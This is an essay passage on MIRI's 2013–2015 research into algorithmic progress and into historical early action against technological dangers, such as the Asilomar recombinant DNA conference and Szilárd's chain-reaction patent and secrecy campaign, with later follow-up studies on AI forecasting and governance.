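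Part of the apparent slowdown came from how progress was measured. Going from 90% to 93.2% removes about a third of the errors, if the two figures are comparable, even though the gain looks small. Grace noted that an extra percentage point of accuracy in translation is probably worth much more at 90% than at 30%, and that progress that slows down by one measure always speeds up by another.

Her report also contained evidence that the slowdown was ending. It quotes a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the previous October's ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs. A team led by Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15% when everyone else was at about 25%. LeCun said the method, the convolutional neural network, was old, and credited the result to a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", chips originally designed for computer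 graphics. This implementation let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine.

In her summary, Grace mentioned only that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. With hindsight, this was the most important result in the report, because neural networks trained on large amounts of data later transformed the field. It also exposed a weakness in her method. Subtracting the contribution of hardware assumes that hardware and algorithms contribute separately, but Hinton's team succeeded by fitting an old algorithm to new hardware, and neither would have achieved much without the other.

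Later estimates for AI are much higher than hers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is three times as fast as hardware that doubles in speed every two years, although the uncertainty is large. Progress has not been entirely smooth. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the organization's researchers found in August 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been as big an improvement on some tests as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models.

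### Factoring after 2010

Progress in factoring, by contrast, slowed. Grace's data ended around 2010, when she put the record at 222 digits. At 5.5 digits a year, the record would have passed 310 digits by September 2026. It reached 260 digits early that month, a gain of 38 in about 16 years, or less than two and a half digits a year.

Progress was also far from smooth. According to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), the record set in February 2020 by factoring a 250-digit number stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored a 260-digit number. Scientific American reported that Lu gave very few details of his method at the time, so his announcement did not show how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

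The long pause may partly reflect a lack of effort. Many of the numbers in Grace's data came from a challenge with cash prizes that the company RSA ran from 1991 to 2007, and people had less reason to attempt such factorizations after it ended. Researchers can't tell from a trend in results alone whether a problem has become harder or fewer people are working on it.

### The missing inputs

Grace had good data on results but very little on the work that produced them, which was the most serious limitation of her report. Even when one person had written a chess program, she couldn't tell how many hours that person had spent on it or how many of the ideas had come from others. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated program at the time, said it owed much of its strength to open-source rivals. Yudkowsky had asked how much improvement a given amount of intelligent work would produce,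 and Grace couldn't answer that from results alone.

So Muehlhauser seems right to have admitted that neither work contained new strategic insight. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists Grace's report among the projects meant to teach MIRI something new, and Muehlhauser reported only small gains toward that aim. Yudkowsky had not expected to learn much from a formal model either. He was already confident that an intelligence explosion would happen, so a model that predicted one would not change his plans, though it might persuade outside academics. He would have found a model that contradicted his view far more valuable, but he admitted that he would probably look for a mistake in it.

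Grace identified useful next steps, such as running old programs on modern computers to separate the effects of software and hardware, or finding out how many people had worked on each problem and how they had shared their ideas. Researchers still lack much of this information for AI. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued that the debate over a software-driven intelligence explosion rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realized, and that experiments were the best way to improve it.

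In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell examined how the number of researchers affects the rate of progress. He argued that difficulties in dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might limit even millions of automated researchers. Yudkowsky's 36-month calculation avoids this problem because its researchers become faster, not more numerous, and so finish a chain of dependent steps sooner. Extra researchers may have to wait for the previous step. Trammell thought existing models of an intelligence explosion left out researchers' ability to work in parallel. Grace had listed the effect of team size among her open questions in 2013, but had no data to answer it.

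## Has early action against a technological danger worked before?

In 2013 MIRI was doing technical work for a machine that might not exist for decades. Muehlhauser asked Jonah Sinick to build the strongest version of the objection that, even if AGI is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of this century, it is hard to see how anyone could know so early what to do about it. Action taken now might have no lasting effect, miss its target or make matters worse. If early action against past dangers had usually failed in these ways, MIRI would have less reason to work on Friendly AI and more reason to support general improvements that would help in any crisis, such as better decision-making in governments.

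Muehlhauser mainly wanted historical evidence. Sinick looked for people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction. MIRI promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange.

### Sinick's cases

The first results appeared in MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013). Sinick began with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and resources. At first he took it for a failed prophecy of doom by young authors with no record in forecasting. After reading the book, its critics and its defenders, he decided that many people on both sides had misrepresented it. Its central claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. The book was more careful than its reputation suggests, but it doesn't help much with Muehlhauser's question, because 2100 is still far off and the book made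 no explicit policy recommendations.

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius is a more instructive case. More than a century ago, he worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, and scientists still use his equation. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. Anyone who accepted his conclusions had a humanitarian reason to burn more coal, which would probably have done harm.

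Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Sinick thought Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea and had hardly changed his mind as evidence came in. Nearly 50 years after Wiener's death, little of this had happened, though MIRI acknowledged that it still might.

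The most encouraging story came from the economist Lant Pritchett, who told it to GiveWell, but Sinick found no source or contact who could confirm or refute it. According to Pritchett, the Ford Foundation set up an Indian think tank ten years before the country's 1991 economic crisis. The think tank seemed to achieve nothing for a decade, but most of the people who secured India's successful reforms turned out to have been influenced by it, and the difference to the economy was trillions of dollars.

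For his second study, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), he looked for threats that had arrived at an unpredictable time, when the world had little experience of them. He preferred cases where the stakes were global, policy-makers had strong personal reasons to succeed, and a good outcome required international coordination and long preparation.

None of his cases matched in every respect. Climate change mostly harms poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less to fear from it personally. Smallpox was an ancient disease that several countries had already eliminated before the global campaign began. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a risk. The highest estimate of expected losses was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, whereas the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

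The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match, although Sinick relied on a single book about it by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The crash hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, who still failed to prevent it. Officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI. He drew a similar lesson from a quick look at the Cuban missile crisis. Even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1%, leaders who had every personal reason to avoid it had taken a terrible risk. The ozone layer may be a counterexample, since governments seem to have acted quickly against the chemicals destroying it, but Sinick had read only the first 100 pages of a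 book about it.

MIRI published both sets of findings early to get criticism, and it drew no confident conclusions from either.

### The Asilomar conference

Katja Grace then examined two famous cases in much more depth. Both of her reports came out in 2015, the year Muehlhauser left, but she had begun the work by April 2014, when she interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. When MIRI released the reports, it warned that nobody had separately vetted their conclusions.

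The report MIRI released in June concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step would have been to put the result into living *E. coli*, but Berg held off after another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him this was dangerous. In 1973 a new method made such experiments far easier, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of them. The following February, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, California, and recommended safety rules under which the research could resume.

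In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) compared the conference with AI safety work on six features. Alexander Berger of GiveWell had said in a conversation that these features made AI safety work look unpromising to him. Grace wanted to know whether successful efforts really lack them.

| Feature that makes success look unlikely | Asilomar |
|---|---|
| The problem is unlike earlier ones | Partly: the organisms were new, but science already knew many dangerous ones |
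| Eminent scientists are not very concerned | No: they led the effort |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes |
| The response is useful only against the predicted danger | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| People get little feedback on whether the response works | Yes, as far as Grace could tell |
| Action begins 15 years or more before the danger | No: the risky experiments were already possible |

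The concern that led to Asilomar had much stronger support within its own field than AI risk had in 2015. Three of the five organizers, Berg, David Baltimore and Sydney Brenner, won Nobel Prizes in 1975 or later, though some eminent scientists disagreed with them. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon turned against it. Baltimore recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Asilomar therefore can't show whether people can prepare for a danger decades ahead. If anything, it suggests that they can sometimes manage without such preparation, since Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years earlier.

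Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so the conference participants predicted the danger poorly. Their caution may still have been reasonable, because a small chance of an epidemic can justify a pause. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known that the risk was low.

The organizers achieved most of their immediate aims. Everyone observed the moratorium, although nobody could enforce it. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Laboratory safety also improved, because the guidelines forced many newcomers to the field to learn to handle microbes for the first time. The scientists also plausibly averted government regulation, which was a success from their point of view, but whether it was good for the public depends on who should regulate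 such work.

It is harder to say how much the guidelines would have helped if the danger had been real. Grace imagined organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the rate. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem. If a single escape would destroy civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month. A safeguard against a catastrophe that can happen only once therefore has to be nearly perfect to be worth much. Even at the lower rate of six escapes a year, the chance of a year without one would be about 0.25% (e⁻⁶), assuming escapes happen at random.

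Grace also doubted that the participants would have closed down a large part of their field if the evidence of danger had been worrying but inconclusive. Several noticed that people thought only their own experiments were safe. Pollack said he would probably have rationalized away his own concerns if his work had been at stake. But self-interest sometimes favored caution. On the last night, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what scientists might owe if their research hurt someone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

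### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

Leó Szilárd, a physicist who fled Germany after Hitler took power, comes closer to what Muehlhauser was looking for. Grace's report on him followed in October. According to MIRI's *New report*, Szilárd was right that physicists could start a nuclear chain reaction, that a bomb using one would be thousands of times as powerful as any in existence, and that such weapons might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany.

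Leo Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon and more than four years before anyone discovered fission. His idea needed a reaction in which one neutron released two or more, but he didn't know which reaction would do this, and many of his guesses were wrong. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that nobody had good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work.

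Sinick had set the patent aside for almost the opposite reason. He thought the prediction was too easy, because anything that produces a huge amount of concentrated energy can obviously be a weapon. Both could be right, since the bomb was easy to predict once you assumed a chain reaction, but in 1934 the chain reaction itself was a bold guess.

A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and keep them secret. The War Office turned Szilárd down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd mainly wanted military experts to study the idea and pay for research, and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. MIRI considered his purpose unclear and concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The patent's main benefit may have been that Szilárd kept thinking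 about the problem and so saw the importance of fission as soon as he heard of it.

Physicists next needed to know how many neutrons each fission released. Szilárd measured them himself and asked other scientists not to publish on the subject. He persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused. Joliot-Curie reported an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted figure is about 2.5) and noted that a chain reaction seemed possible. In MIRI's account, his paper led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programs and largely ended Szilárd's effort to prevent publication.

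The secrecy outlived this defeat, so "largely ended" is too strong. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* quotes Grace's report that by May 1940 physicists across the United States knew Szilárd as the leading advocate of secrecy, and that he and his collaborators had won over many key scientists and journal editors. Their system for reviewing papers before publication later became part of the Manhattan Project's security. Wellerstein regards this as Szilárd's most important contribution. It probably slowed German research somewhat, but that may have mattered little, since the German program fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

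Szilárd's best-known action probably mattered less. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and that the United States should look into them. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that history would have gone very differently without it, though he acknowledges that this is speculative and that he puts the point more strongly than most historians do. In his account, Roosevelt set up a committee that paid for a modest amount of research, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth pursuing. British scientists then worked out that the United States could build one. The committee's chairman did not pass on their report, so a British envoy made the case directly to Vannevar Bush, a senior science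 administrator, who took control of the research and turned it into a production program by late 1942.

Szilárd believed that the Allies were racing Hitler to the bomb, as *Are you really in a race?* recounts, but Germany was far behind. If his letter had been more influential, it might have been a mistake, because it could have brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner to counter a threat much weaker than he thought.

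Szilárd had no more success later, when he opposed using the bomb on Japan. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviewed a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilárd and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence such decisions. The report's lesson is that people can reliably affect a decision only if they make it themselves. Langosco accepted a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions involved.

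AI Impacts used Berger's features to compare the patent with AI safety work and rated it a reasonably good match. The threat was new, most physicists ignored it for at least five years, and there was little chance to learn from mistakes. The bomb came 11 years after the patent, not 15, though Szilárd may have expected it to take longer. The letter is a weaker match because he wrote it only six years before the first bomb.

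### Asilomar as a model for AI

Scientists and companies have rarely restrained themselves in this way. One researcher later examined 20 possible cases and found six that resembled AI development and were documented well enough to study. The two most successful were Asilomar and Szilárd's secrecy campaign. The others were efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA and nanotechnology researchers. Restraint seemed more likely when the danger was vivid, the field was small, and journals and eminent scientists supported the effort. The threat of government regulation often helped too, though it seems to have played no part in Szilárd's case. These findings are tentative because there were only six cases, most of them from biology.

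AI researchers have copied Asilomar directly. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at the same site, and it produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this repeated a fault of the original, in which the people developing a technology decided what counted as a problem and the public could only react. They also note that many of the original organizers attended an anniversary meeting in 2000 where participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become too polarized for consensus, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves.

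The complaint about democracy concerns who has the right to make the rules, and insiders could write rules that prevent an accident without consulting anyone. Commercial pressure is a more practical problem. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. No leading AI developer paused, although every laboratory had observed the biologists' moratorium in 1974. Grace had quoted the astronomer Martin Rees's suspicion that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition is more intense.

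The February 2025 summit for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 recombinant DNA conference did not seek a single agreement and ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted 27 separate appeals, each endorsed by at least a tenth of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Some dealt with AI or with biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organizers had deliberately excluded.

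Software is harder to contain than a microbe in a sealed laboratory, because developers lose control of every copy of a model once they publish it. One example from the summit was Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

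### What famous cases can show

Neither of Grace's cases shows someone foreseeing a danger decades ahead and preventing it. Szilárd had little effect, although he foresaw a great deal. The scientists at Asilomar changed how laboratories worked, but the danger they were worried about barely existed. Even a clear success would have shown only that early action can work, not how often it does.

Carl Shulman had raised this problem as soon as Sinick announced his project in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, Sinick's LessWrong username, 2013). Shulman argued that many of the proposed cases were famous because someone had been right or had made a difference, so the ratio of successes to failures was almost meaningless. He thought that systematic differences between the successes and failures might still be interesting. Sinick replied that "meaningless" was too strong and that he was not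 simply counting cases. To address the problem, a reader of *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* suggested choosing a field and studying every long-term prediction in it, for example by taking the first 100 studies that a database search returned.

Researchers at AI Impacts, not MIRI, later widened the search. For the *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of some 20 cases and scored them from 0 to 10 on criteria similar to Berger's. A high score meant that a case resembled AI safety work, whether or not the action had succeeded. Szilárd scored 7.2 and Asilomar 5.7. No new case scored higher than Szilárd, though antibiotic resistance came close at 7.1, because Alexander Fleming had warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes. The scores were very uncertain, and more than half the cases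 could plausibly have ranked above Szilárd.

The new cases differed from AI safety work most clearly in how much people could learn as they went along. Even planners who seemed to have only one chance usually had something to learn from. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could study earlier hurricanes. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart 2023) examined the highest-scoring new case more closely and also found that feedback was more reliable there than for AI. Korzekwa's survey left open whether feedback is so common that people working on AI will get it too, or whether AI is a rare exception. The evidence that AI is an exception was mostly theoretical, whereas several cases had turned out to offer more feedback than expected.

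Muehlhauser returned to the subject in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. He complained that most arguments about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with optimists listing old forecasts that looked prescient and pessimists listing ones that had failed badly. He looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study that aimed to check at least 400 such forecasts.

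He learned little from this. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made with 50% confidence and a bad one for forecasts made with 90%. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether they had predicted something difficult or obvious. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had run much better studies, but when he published his main results in 2005, few of his ten-year forecasts and none of his 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser's colleagues decided to keep making numerical long-range forecasts about their own grants so they could eventually check those.
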